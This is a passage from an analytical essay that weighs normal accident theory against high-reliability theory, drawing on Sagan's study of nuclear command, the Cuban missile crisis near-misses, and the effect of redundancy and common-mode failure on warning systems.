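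A greater difficulty is that defenders of the theory can explain any failure after the event. When the submarine USS *Greeneville* struck a Japanese fishing vessel in 2001, the sonar operator and a technician had not questioned what their captain was doing, although their jobs required them to. APSF (2003), an American foundation concerned with patient safety in anaesthesia, published an account in which the crew's culture went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". This may be true, in which case a good culture offers little protection, because it can be lost so quickly. But if defenders treat every accident as evidence that the organisation had stopped being reliable, no accident can count against the theory. Normal accident theory has the opposite problem, because no period without accidents can count against it.

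### Were the cases as dangerous as they looked?

The Berkeley cases challenge Perrow only if they were complex and tightly coupled, and Leveson and colleagues argue that they were not. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, and limiting what passes from one to the next. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that somebody can correct a mistake before two of them collide. Rochlin and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that controllers deliberately stay well within safe limits, with fixed rules such as a five-mile gap between aircraft.

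This objection holds for air traffic control. Perrow recommended loosening the coupling in dangerous systems where possible, so a loosened system that is safe supports his advice. The Berkeley group can fairly reply that it takes a disciplined organisation to keep aircraft five miles apart, hour after hour, when airlines would like to fit more of them in.

The carriers are a harder case. Leveson and colleagues point out that the researchers watched them in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights, send aircraft elsewhere or cancel flying in bad weather. But they go too far in concluding that safety did not have to compete with any other goal. Rochlin and colleagues described ships that carried as many aircraft as possible, although a less crowded deck would have been safer, and officers who were reluctant to admit that they were not ready. Still, Rochlin and colleagues agreed that a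 navy has to accept more risk in wartime, and they had no wartime observations to show how well the deck crew's habits would hold up.

The organisations studied also understood their own technology unusually well. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in them "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", so these organisations are a poor test of a theory about unforeseen interactions. Carrier aviation also changed slowly, which gave crews decades to learn from their mistakes.

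Finally, Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but reliable parts can still make an unsafe system. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent, the movement produced a brief signal that the software registered as a landing. The software then shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. Similarly, a launch crew can reliably carry out an order based on a false alarm.

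### Nuclear command as an untested case

Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons and presented it as a rival to Perrow's, a framing La Porte later disputed. On paper, nuclear command meets much of the original definition. Society demands that it never fail, and nobody can learn to avoid nuclear war by trial and error. But it fits Rochlin's last criterion badly, because secrecy can hide a failure in a nuclear force for years, whereas passengers and reporters soon notice when air traffic control breaks down.

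Practice is the other important difference. Carrier crews landed aircraft thousands of times on each deployment and saw at once whether they had done it properly. Warning officers also get regular practice from false alarms, so the theory may describe them fairly well. But a president deciding whether to launch on warning would be doing it for the first time, within a few minutes and with no earlier mistakes to learn from.

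## How did Scott Sagan set the two theories against each other?

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan looked for episodes in nuclear history where the two theories led to opposite expectations, then checked what had happened. He used interviews and documents from archives that the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as formerly classified.

The *AMMA Journal* (2004), a health journal that reviewed the book, lists the main cases: the American response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, NORAD's warning system in later years, and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland. Sagan also used a further alert, during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, to check whether the forces had learned from their earlier mistakes.

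Sagan asked whether the conditions that high-reliability theorists recommend were present in each case and whether they made any difference to safety, according to *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Portuguese lecture slides on the book's first chapter. The second question is a better test of the theory. If SAC failed to meet one of the conditions, the theory may still be true, although it then offers no reassurance about SAC. But if SAC met a condition and it did not help, or did harm, that is evidence against the theory.

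### A hard case for normal accident theory

Sagan chose nuclear weapons partly because they looked like a bad subject for Perrow's theory. A theory gains more credit when it succeeds where its rival should have the advantage. The slides list four reasons to expect high-reliability theory to do better here:

- No nuclear weapon had gone off by accident, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred.
- American leaders gave a high priority to preventing both.
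- The armed forces isolate their members from the rest of society, train them intensively and discipline them strictly, all of which could make them more reliable.
- Secrecy makes the subject difficult to study.

Money was also plentiful, and a rich organisation can afford more safeguards than a poor one. Secrecy was a different sort of obstacle, because it made it harder for a researcher to find out that the forces were unsafe but did not make them safer.

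The case was an easier test for normal accident theory than this list suggests, because Perrow had already put nuclear weapons and early warning among his complex, tightly coupled systems. Safety problems there should not have greatly surprised anyone who accepted his chart. Nuclear command is still a good place to compare the theories, because it combined a dangerous kind of technology with an organisation that had unusual advantages.

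### The paired predictions

Sagan summarised the disagreement in a table that Borrie reproduces. The table gives each school's general claim about accidents, then six more specific disagreements, shortened here.

| Subject | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other goals |
| Redundancy | Duplication and overlap make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | Backups often cause accidents, because they add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
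| Decentralised authority | People on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises quickly | Complexity requires local freedom, but tight coupling requires central control |
| Culture and discipline | A culture of reliability leads people on the spot to respond correctly and consistently | Strict military discipline and isolation are incompatible with democratic values |
| Training | Constant operations, training and simulation keep reliability high | Nobody can train for events that are unimagined, too dangerous or politically unacceptable |
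| Learning from error | Trial and error works, with help from anticipation and simulation | Denial, faulty reporting and rewritten history cripple learning |

A historian can test the first pair by looking for occasions when improving safety meant giving up money or readiness. If commanders chose safety, that would support high-reliability theory. Borrie gives two examples against it, from work published after Sagan's book. In the 1970s, scientists at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed extra safety measures for warheads, and the Air Force resisted because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. The government also kept ageing Titan missiles, with their hazardous liquid fuel, in service longer than was safe so that it could bargain them away in arms talks. The people responsible may have sincerely wanted to prevent accidents, but they also had other goals.

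Redundancy supports high-reliability theory when a backup catches a fault that the main system missed, and normal accident theory when the backup itself causes a problem. Sagan feared that this second outcome might occur with the armed bombers that SAC flew over Thule to monitor the warning radar there. A historian will probably find cases of both kinds, but the successes may be under-recorded because people are more likely to document a failure.

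Both theories accept that people on the spot need some freedom, so an example of a junior officer thinking quickly does not settle the third disagreement. Evidence for high-reliability theory would be cases in which local staff corrected errors while the centre kept firm control of the weapons. Evidence for normal accident theory would be cases in which local improvisation created a new danger, or central rules stopped people from dealing with a fault they could see.

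The entry on discipline in the normal accident column is a value judgment more than a prediction, because no incident at a missile base could show whether a democracy should accept military discipline in its hazardous industries. The nuclear forces already had such discipline, so Sagan could test its effect by looking at whether crews readily reported their own mistakes, which would support high-reliability theory, or covered for one another, which would support normal accident theory.

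Training supports high-reliability theory if rehearsed responses worked in a real emergency. It counts against the theory if nobody had rehearsed for the emergency, or if the training caused it, as when test or exercise tapes produced false attack warnings in 1962 and 1979.

The disagreement about learning is the easiest to test, because a researcher can check whether an organisation changed its procedures after an incident and whether the same thing happened again. An accurate report followed by a lasting repair would favour high-reliability theory, while altered evidence followed by the same dangerous operation a few years later would favour normal accident theory.

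### Interests, blame and loyalty

Perrow had explained accidents mainly by the structure of the technology. Sagan added a political explanation, which he later summarised in his half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Sagan and Waltz, 2003), a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. He started from a disagreement over what organisations are like. High-reliability theorists do not assume that people are perfectly rational. In a passage quoted in the online essay *High reliability organizations*, Sagan credits them with the "much more plausible belief" that a well-designed organisation can make up for human weaknesses. To do so, the organisation needs fairly clear and stable goals.

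Sagan doubted that large organisations do. He drew on the garbage can model from organisation theory, in which goals are inconsistent, members only partly understand their own technology, and people come and go during each decision. Some senior officials may care most about safety, while others want higher output, a bigger unit or a promotion. He thought these conflicts helped explain why organisations build dangerous systems. For example, a new backup system may give the unit that runs it more staff, money and independence. It also lets leaders show that they have done something after an accident, whether or not it makes another accident less likely.

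Conflicting interests also affect what an organisation can learn. When something goes wrong, leaders have reason to blame the most junior person involved, because this clears the leaders and because firing an operator usually costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents when they can. The leaders then see fewer reports and have less reason to think that anything needs changing. Aircraft carrier crews escaped this cycle by commending people who admitted mistakes, so it is not universal, but Sagan claimed that it is common even in forces with strong reasons to avoid it.

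Strict discipline can make the problem worse. Sagan argued that a strong culture may lead members to worry too much about the organisation's reputation, dismiss critics inside and outside it, and sometimes hide the evidence. High-reliability theorists value the same loyalty because it makes people act consistently, but it is harmful when somebody needs to point out that the organisation is wrong.

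One of his later examples, about vulnerability to attack, involves the same motives. In the mid-1950s SAC planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases near the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could destroy them. Air Force rules made this worse by crowding the facilities at each base together to save money on pipes, roads and utilities. When civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out the danger, SAC officers resisted because they feared outside interference and embarrassment in front of Congress. The plans changed only after the analysts bypassed SAC and briefed senior Air Force leaders.

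Perrow welcomed these additions and wrote in a review that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that bringing in interest groups and power replaces the original theory instead of extending it. The objection is strong, because careerism, scapegoating and cover-ups can cause accidents in simple, loosely coupled systems too, so evidence of them in the nuclear forces does not show that Perrow was right about complexity and coupling. These problems also seem easier to reduce than the complexity of a warning system. Sagan credits strong civilian control with correcting some of the American military's worst habits, as it did with the bomber bases. Incidents that result largely from such politics are therefore weaker evidence that accidents are inevitable.

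### Sagan's verdict

Sagan decided in favour of normal accident theory. Borrie reports that Sagan found the American nuclear weapons complex had every characteristic in the normal accident column of his table. Sagan also documented indiscipline, alcoholism, drug abuse and mental illness among people who worked with the weapons, problems that even an elite force had failed to screen out.

Sagan's closing judgement, which Milan quotes, was more generous than this suggests. He wrote that the military had done its job "with less success than we knew" but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". He attributed the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than to incompetence.

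Sagan argued that people who expect nuclear weapons to remain safe indefinitely should have to make their case, and should not rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed". He did not conclude that an accidental war had been likely in any given year, and he gave no figure for its probability. He later recommended changes that would loosen the coupling: the United States and Russia would move towards very small arsenals, store weapon components away from the missiles and aircraft, and put civilians in charge of the warheads.

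If normal accident theory was the better guide, we still need to explain why the military did better than one should have expected. The reason may have been luck, or it may have been the training, backups and discipline that high-reliability theorists admire. Sagan could consistently hold that these practices helped a good deal but were not enough. The two theories would then disagree mainly about how much risk remains, which would be a narrower victory for normal accident theory than the table suggests.

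### Can near-misses count against a theory of rare accidents?

Neither school expected nuclear catastrophes to be frequent, so the absence of one is only weak evidence for either theory over the other. Suppose, for illustration, that normal accident theory implied a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and high-reliability theory a 0.01 per cent chance. The probability of no catastrophe from 1945 to 1993 would then be about 62 per cent under normal accident theory and 99.5 per cent under high-reliability theory. The clean record would favour high-reliability theory, but only by about 1.6 to 1. Sagan made a similar point without numbers, noting that nuclear weapons had existed for only about 50 years and in few countries, and that unprecedented events are common in history.

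He therefore turned to near-misses, but simply counting them cannot show which side is right, a problem the slides call a Catch-22. In every near-miss, something went wrong and something kept it from getting worse, so a supporter of Perrow can point to the failure while a supporter of the Berkeley group points to the recovery. The more near-misses a historian finds, the more often the safeguards seem to have worked. Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* takes the optimistic view, attributing the lack of any loss from false alarms mostly to very conservative engineering.

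Sagan tested what the theories implied about where and why things would go wrong. He used normal accident theory to identify when and where trouble was likely, then searched the records from those times and places. This partly answers the complaint that Perrow's chart was circular, because Sagan had to look for problems that were not already well known. He also examined what had ended each incident, which in his view was often one person's common sense, Soviet restraint, or luck.

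The American organisation deserves no credit for accidents that luck or Soviet restraint prevented. Common sense is harder to classify, because high-reliability theorists want organisations to trust the judgement of the person closest to the problem. Even the clearest cases are open to argument. In October 1962, NORAD heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, and learned that the report was false only when nothing exploded. No safeguard had exposed the error in time, but nobody started a war while NORAD waited, and a defender of the system could count that as a safeguard.

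Sagan's evidence is therefore stronger against some parts of high-reliability theory than others. A falsified report is a failure of learning whether or not a war follows, so it can count against the theory's prediction that organisations learn from their errors. It is much weaker evidence of how close the forces came to catastrophe.

Sagan's search also had a weakness. He found trouble where he expected it, much as the Berkeley group found good habits in organisations it had chosen for their good records. A researcher this persistent would find some embarrassing files in almost any large organisation. A stricter test would compare the rate of incidents during tense alerts with the rate in quiet periods, or compare nuclear forces with similar organisations that have more time to recover from mistakes. The archives are a poor basis for such a comparison because, if Sagan was right about blame,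 many of the people involved never reported what happened.

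## What do the Cuban missile crisis incidents show?

The Cuban missile crisis put American nuclear forces on their highest alert of the Cold War, so it best shows how they behaved under strain. It began on 16 October 1962, when President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of the island, and American forces went to DEFCON 3. SAC went to DEFCON 2 two days later. The most dangerous phase ended on 28 October, when Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) describes an American invasion as the default plan if Khrushchev had refused. Some of the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba were ready for use, and the island held about 40,000 Soviet troops, many times more than the CIA believed.

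Several things went wrong in the American forces during the two-week crisis, including false warnings. These warnings were virtually unknown for many years, according to the National Security Archive, and much of what outsiders now know about them comes from Sagan's research.

### The bear at Duluth

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the security fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, bad wiring turned the alarm into a launch signal for the base's interceptors, F-106As carrying nuclear weapons. Commanders did not hold drills at DEFCON 3, and the pilots had been told so, which led them to believe that war had begun.

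According to a list of incidents from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which follows Sagan's book where accounts differ, the intruder at Duluth was a bear. Volk Field contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake, but the aircraft were already starting down the runway. Someone drove out from the command centre and signalled to the pilots to stop.

This is close to the kind of accident Perrow described. An animal on a fence and a badly wired alarm are minor problems, and neither alone would have sent nuclear-armed aircraft down a runway. The alert made things worse by removing the pilots' best reason to doubt the signal. A high-reliability theorist would point to the recovery, in which people on the spot checked with the source and improvised a way to stop the aircraft within minutes.

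The incident was also less dangerous than it sounds. Interceptors are designed to shoot down bombers, so these pilots were not about to attack the Soviet Union. The more likely harms were a crash with nuclear weapons on board or an attack on a friendly aircraft mistaken for an enemy.

### A test launch from Vandenberg

Vandenberg Air Force Base in California regularly tested ICBMs. When the alert began, crews fitted nuclear warheads to all the missiles except one Atlas due for testing later that week. They launched the Atlas at 4 a.m. on 26 October without further orders from Washington. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account of the launch and puts the number of newly armed missiles at nine. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calls the test missile a Titan, but Sagan identifies it as an Atlas.

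No equipment failed, and the crew followed an approved schedule. But Soviet observers might have noticed the base arming its missiles and then mistaken the test for the start of an attack. No American safeguard dealt with this possibility, because the people managing the crisis in Washington did not know about the launch.

Normal accident theory explains the incident well. A peacetime test programme and a wartime alert shared one base, and nobody had considered how they might affect each other. High-reliability theory explains it less well, because sensitivity to operations should have led somebody to question launching an ICBM during the crisis.

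But the launch probably did not come close to causing a war. Michael Krepon points out in the Arms Control Wonk article that the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites in 1962. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation assumes that Soviet observers were watching American missile bases closely, but offers no evidence that they saw this launch. If they did not, the incident shows how little Washington knew about its own forces, and the same mistake would have been more dangerous once the Soviet Union had early-warning satellites.

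### Improvised launch arrangements at Malmstrom

The Air Force was still installing its first Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana when the crisis began. In its hurry to get them ready, it skipped the normal handover procedures and safety checks. The equipment and codes that enabled a launch were supposed to stay in separate storage. But when the first missile was ready on 26 October, no armed guards were available to escort the equipment and codes, so the staff put everything in the silo together. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a single operator could then have launched a fully armed missile at the Soviet Union.

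Sagan also reported that when investigators examined the arrangements at Malmstrom after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from learning that officers had been able to launch missiles on their own.

At Malmstrom the risk was an unauthorised launch, and it lasted for days, whereas the other American incidents involved a false alarm or a sudden emergency. Crews repeatedly took missiles off alert to correct faults, which suggests that they were still looking for problems. Nobody is known to have tried to launch a missile without an order. A high-reliability theorist could credit training and discipline for this, but the rules requiring several people to act together exist because no military wants to depend on every individual's discipline.

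The case supports normal accident theory in two ways. Under pressure, personnel at the base chose readiness over safety, or "always" over "never". The cover-up then kept the organisation from learning what its own people had done. Unlike the aircraft carrier crews, somebody at Malmstrom evidently expected the truth to bring punishment or embarrassment.

### The U-2 over Siberia

During the crisis, American U-2 aircraft kept flying near the Arctic to collect radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. One had strayed into Soviet airspace in August. In October, commanders told U-2 pilots to stay at least 100 miles from Soviet airspace, but on the night of 26 October they sent a pilot on a new route over the North Pole, where he could check his position only with a sextant. The aurora interfered with his star readings, and he flew over the Chukotka peninsula in eastern Siberia.

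Soviet fighters took off with orders to shoot down the pilot, Charles Maultsby. He contacted an American command post, which told him to fly east, but he ran out of fuel while still over Siberia. American F-102A fighters went to meet him and keep the Soviet aircraft out of Alaska. The F-102As carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which their pilots were physically able to fire without authorization. Maultsby glided out of Soviet airspace before the Soviet fighters could intercept him, according to *5 Cold War Close Calls*.

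The Soviet fighter pilots may not deserve the credit some accounts give them for showing restraint by not shooting. If they had orders to shoot and never got close enough, the outcome depended on how far an unpowered U-2 could glide. Soviet leaders did show restraint in not treating the intrusion as the start of an attack. The command post's directions also helped, but nobody on the American side could control whether the two groups of fighters met.

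SAC had a similar problem with its bombers. On 23 August a nuclear-armed B-52 made a navigational error and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace near Wrangel Island. SAC decided to use a less provocative route but had not issued the orders by October, so bombers flew the old route around the clock throughout the crisis. In both cases the organisation had received a warning two months earlier and recognised the danger, but had not finished dealing with it.

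The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* calls 27 October the most dangerous day of the crisis and quotes Kennedy's complaint that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". In the U-2's case, commanders gave pilots an order about distance, then chose a route on which a pilot could easily break it by accident.

### Three false warnings from the emergency radars

American missile-warning radars faced north, towards the Soviet Union, and none could detect a missile from Cuba. The Air Force had neglected defences to the south for some time. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, records that it was moving the only permanent fighter squadron in Florida to Massachusetts just as relations with Cuba were collapsing. When the missiles appeared in Cuba, the Air Force hastily turned three radars, at Moorestown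 in New Jersey, Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama, towards the island in an operation called Falling Leaves.

Kelly's *Operation Falling Leaves* (2012) reproduces much of Sagan's account of these radars. Moorestown began watching Cuba on 24 October, but Laredo was not working until the 28th, and its crews lacked adequate training. Thomasville was out of service for more than 16 per cent of the operation because it lacked spare parts and maintenance instructions. Even a perfect system would have given only about five minutes' warning of a missile from Cuba.

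High-reliability theory implied that three overlapping radars would be dependable, while normal accident theory suggested that a complicated system put together in a hurry would produce false warnings. Log books, unit histories and interviews showed at least three serious false warnings. The official report afterwards still supported high-reliability theory, since it mentioned none and recommended setting up the system again in any future crisis.

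On 26 October, the Air Force launched a Titan II missile from Florida on a test flight over the Atlantic. The Pentagon had considered how such launches might look from Cuba, and had postponed one on 24 October that would have passed over the island. But nobody had arranged to tell the operators of the new American radars about the other tests. The operators at Moorestown saw a missile on their screens and spent a few tense minutes working out that it was heading away from the United States. The Air Defense Command immediately sent a colonel to Florida to arrange advance notice of launches, and no further test caused an alarm.

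Sagan called this both good and bad news. One radar had correctly identified the missile without help from a second, and the organisation had fixed the problem within about a day. High-reliability theorists expect this kind of learning, and it happened in the middle of the crisis.

Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and told NORAD by telephone that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. The facility that normally told them about passing satellites had been doing other work since the crisis began, and the overlapping radars that might have revealed the error were not operating. NORAD alerted its whole command. After 9.02 passed without an explosion, Moorestown reported the mistake.

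Moorestown is a much better supported location for this incident than Alabama, where some later accounts place it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation names Moorestown in a list that follows Sagan's book where details are disputed, and Sagan worked from the log books. The confusion may come from the radar at Thomasville, Alabama. In a comment on Kelly's article, a man who says he was an operator there recalls a separate false launch that the crew quickly recognised.

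At 5.26 p.m. on 28 October, the newly operational Laredo radar misidentified a satellite as two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report had come from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct the mistake. By the time the NORAD commander heard about the report, nobody had reported an impact, and officers put little trust in the warning.

The morning alarm at Moorestown fits normal accident theory especially well. The tape and the satellite were both harmless, but they coincided by chance when two possible sources of correction were missing. In the afternoon, the extra radar produced its own false warning, and NORAD misidentified its source and so gave it too much weight.

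NORAD did not treat either report as proof of an attack, but it is hard to tell how much of this was good judgement, because the morning's warning left so little time to do anything else. The short flight time may even have helped, since the absence of an explosion disproved the report within minutes. If the false report had been of missiles from the Soviet Union, commanders would have waited longer for such proof and had more time to act on the mistake. In 1962, SAC wanted early warning mainly to get its bombers off the ground, and it could recall them if the warning turned out to be false.

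### How close did submarine B-59 come to firing?

The best-known incident of the crisis became public after Sagan's book appeared. Four Soviet submarines set out for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme heat and failing equipment on board. On 27 October, American ships hunting one of them, B-59, dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant to signal it to surface.

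The submariners' own accounts are less clear-cut than the popular version and concern two separate moments. In the popular version, which Arms Control Wonk repeats, three officers voted on whether to fire the nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed it.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, described the first, when the submarine was still underwater. In his recollection, which the National Security Archive published in translation, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and shouted, "We will die but we will sink them all". He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Peace News reports that the historian Serhii Plokhy found similar recollections from the submarine's navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, and a torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko. Both said Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo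 and then changed his mind.

The second moment came after B-59 had surfaced that night to charge its batteries. Arkhipov later described aircraft flying 20 to 30 metres overhead, powerful searchlights and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Plokhy gives a similar account, in which the Americans were dropping flares to photograph the submarine.

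The National Security Archive (2022) assesses this evidence. None of the four men who said that Savitsky called for the torpedo after surfacing witnessed the exchange on the conning tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. Savitsky left no known account. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997, and never said that Savitsky had ordered a nuclear attack. He did say that a captain in Savitsky's position might have dived at once and, believing he was at war, used his weapons. Arkhipov was angry that the story had come out, so even this limited admission has some value as evidence.

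The commanders' draft report from December 1962 does not mention the incident, and neither do documents that the Russian defence ministry released in 2022. The National Security Archive takes the omission from the 1962 draft as a sign that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret. That is plausible, since they had good reason to hide it, but they would also have left it out if nothing very serious had happened.

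The historian Sergey Radchenko is more sceptical. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, he writes that the story rests on "contradictory oral history" and agrees with another historian that the chance of it leading to nuclear war was "exceedingly small". The chance could have been small even if Savitsky did call for the torpedo, because somebody still had to pass on the order, the crew had to prepare and fire the weapon, and Kennedy had to respond to the loss of American ships with a wider nuclear attack.

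On the present evidence, Savitsky probably did call for the nuclear torpedo at least once. There is little reason to believe that a formal vote took place, and in Ketov's account the order given on the surface never reached the officer in charge of the weapon. Nobody can say how likely Savitsky would have been to fire the torpedo if Arkhipov had been on another boat.

High-reliability theorists can reasonably see B-59 as a case in which Arkhipov, a calm and experienced officer, noticed what his captain had missed and corrected him. But Arkhipov was chief of staff for all four submarines and could travel on only one, so if his presence made the difference, the other three crews lacked that protection. The American signalling procedure also added to the danger, because it used explosions to signal to a frightened crew that they were not under attack.

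### The incidents compared

| Incident | What went wrong | What ended it | High-reliability reading | Normal accident reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volk Field, 25 October | Bear set off a badly wired alarm | A check with Duluth, then a quick-thinking driver | Local staff corrected the error | Two small faults combined, and the alert made them convincing |
| Vandenberg, 26 October | ICBM test went ahead beside armed missiles | Nothing on the American side; Soviet forces probably did not see it | Weak case for the theory | Test schedule and alert interacted unexpectedly |
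| Moorestown, 26 October | Nobody warned the radar about a test | Operators tracked the missile's course | Good judgement and fast learning | A new safeguard created a new way to be wrong |
| Malmstrom, from 26 October | One person could launch a missile | Nobody tried to | Discipline held | Readiness beat safety, and a cover-up followed |
| U-2, 26–27 October | Pilot got lost over Siberia | A long glide, directions from the ground and Soviet restraint | Ground staff helped the pilot recover | An old problem recurred at the worst time |
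| B-59, 27 October | Captain thought war had begun | Probably Arkhipov, perhaps helped by a blocked stairway | A second officer corrected the first | Signals looked like an attack |
| Moorestown, 28 October | Test tape coincided with a satellite | The predicted explosion did not happen | Officers did not rush to act | Harmless events combined while backups were missing |
| Laredo, 28 October | Satellite looked like two missiles | Nobody reported an impact | Officers doubted the report | The extra radar added a false warning |

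### Did the safeguards hold?

A good deal of evidence supports the optimistic reading. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, and none of the false warnings led to an order to attack. SAC's B-52s flew about 20 million miles on alert during the crisis and its aftermath without a reported accident. NORAD added more than 100 fighters to the defence of Florida in about a week. According to the American Historical Association, NORAD's rules required the fighters to try to divert a Cuban or Soviet aircraft before attacking it.

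Defenders of this reading can also point out that many further steps lay between each incident and a war. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later judged the risk small because of the "prudence and unchallenged final control of the two leaders". Radchenko's account of the Soviet side partly supports his judgement. Khrushchev was horrified when Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, hinted at a nuclear strike, and from 22 October Moscow repeatedly forbade its commander in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without further authorisation.

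Bundy's argument works well for the false warnings. A mistaken report from Moorestown could start a nuclear war only if other people believed it and Kennedy gave the order, and Kennedy was looking for a way to avoid war. The argument is less convincing for Malmstrom, the F-102As and B-59, where people far below the two leaders had physical control of a usable nuclear weapon. Khrushchev's caution could not stop Savitsky from firing a torpedo, although it might have helped to limit what happened next. Sagan feared that one nuclear explosion would have caused enough confusion to make further mistakes and overreactions likely.

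The leaders also had less control than they thought. Glaeser argues that moving forces from peacetime routines to a crisis footing weakened each leader's command over his own forces, while each assumed the other remained in charge. Either could therefore mistake a local officer's decision for a deliberate move by the other side. In Europe, the NATO commander, General Lauris Norstad, agreed with the British prime minister not to put the alliance on alert, to avoid provoking Moscow, but several of his subordinates raised the readiness of their bases anyway. British Bomber Command, without authority from the prime minister or the defence minister, prepared its nuclear forces to launch within 15 minutes. Soviet intelligence could easily have seen these moves as preparation for a coordinated attack.

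Some alarming stories from the crisis have weaker evidence than others. The British astronomer Bernard Lovell wrote that when a Soviet spacecraft broke up in orbit on 24 October, Americans believed a massive missile attack had begun. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation includes the claim in its list but notes that the NORAD logs for those dates remained classified. Without those logs, there is little basis for treating the breakup as a near-miss.

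In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan compared the superpowers' Cold War experience to "walking across thin ice." The comparison fits the U-2 flight best, because a slightly shorter glide could have brought armed aircraft from both sides together over the border. It fits Volk Field and the first Moorestown alarm less well, because people found and corrected those mistakes. The crisis therefore supports Sagan's claim that some outcomes depended on things no safeguard controlled, but does not show that safeguards were useless or that war was likely.

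Normal accident theory also better predicted where trouble would arise. The hurried radars, the new missiles at Malmstrom and the alarm at Volk Field all became more dangerous because of measures meant to make the country readier for war. The Vandenberg test and the U-2 flight were dangerous because peacetime routines continued during the crisis.

It is harder to argue that these particular incidents were inevitable. Officials could have postponed the Vandenberg test and cancelled the U-2 flight, just as they postponed the launch over Cuba, and informing radar operators about missile tests took only a colonel's visit and a change of procedure. Each remedy was easy and obvious once somebody had thought of the problem. But it was hard to anticipate all such problems during a crisis that lasted less than two weeks, and some of the same risky practices returned when the forces next went on worldwide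 alert in 1973.

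## Does adding backups make warning and command safer?

During the false warnings of October 1962, the backup radars that might have corrected Moorestown's report were not working, while the extra radar at Laredo added another false warning. Engineers use the word redundancy for backup parts, channels or people that keep a system working, or safe, when one fails.

Adding backups appears to make a system much more reliable. Suppose a command post has two communication channels, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being out of order at any moment. If they fail independently, the chance that both are out is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. A third such channel cuts it to 1 in a million. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces this method to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Engineers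 use the same multiplication to claim reliability they could never test. American regulators, for example, want each safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, which is more than 110,000 years.

The calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a power cut. That shared cause would disable both channels 10 times in 10,000. Their remaining failures would coincide by chance about 0.8 times in 10,000 (0.009 × 0.009), for a total of about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the original estimate. A third channel with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 10 in 10,000, and adding more channels could not bring it below that.

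Common-mode failures of this kind have repeatedly surprised engineers. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket failed on a number too large for it to handle, and control passed to its backup. The backup was identical, so it shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. In the NRC's experience, when something is wrong at a nuclear plant, an increased chance of common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of the risk.

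### Either sensor or both?

A warning sensor can be wrong in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real attack. What a second sensor does depends on the rule for combining the two reports. Suppose that on a given occasion each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of either error, and that the sensors err independently:

| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarms per 10,000 occasions without an attack | Misses per 10,000 attacks |
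|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two sensors | 199 | 1 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 | 199 |
| At least two of three sensors | 3 | 3 |

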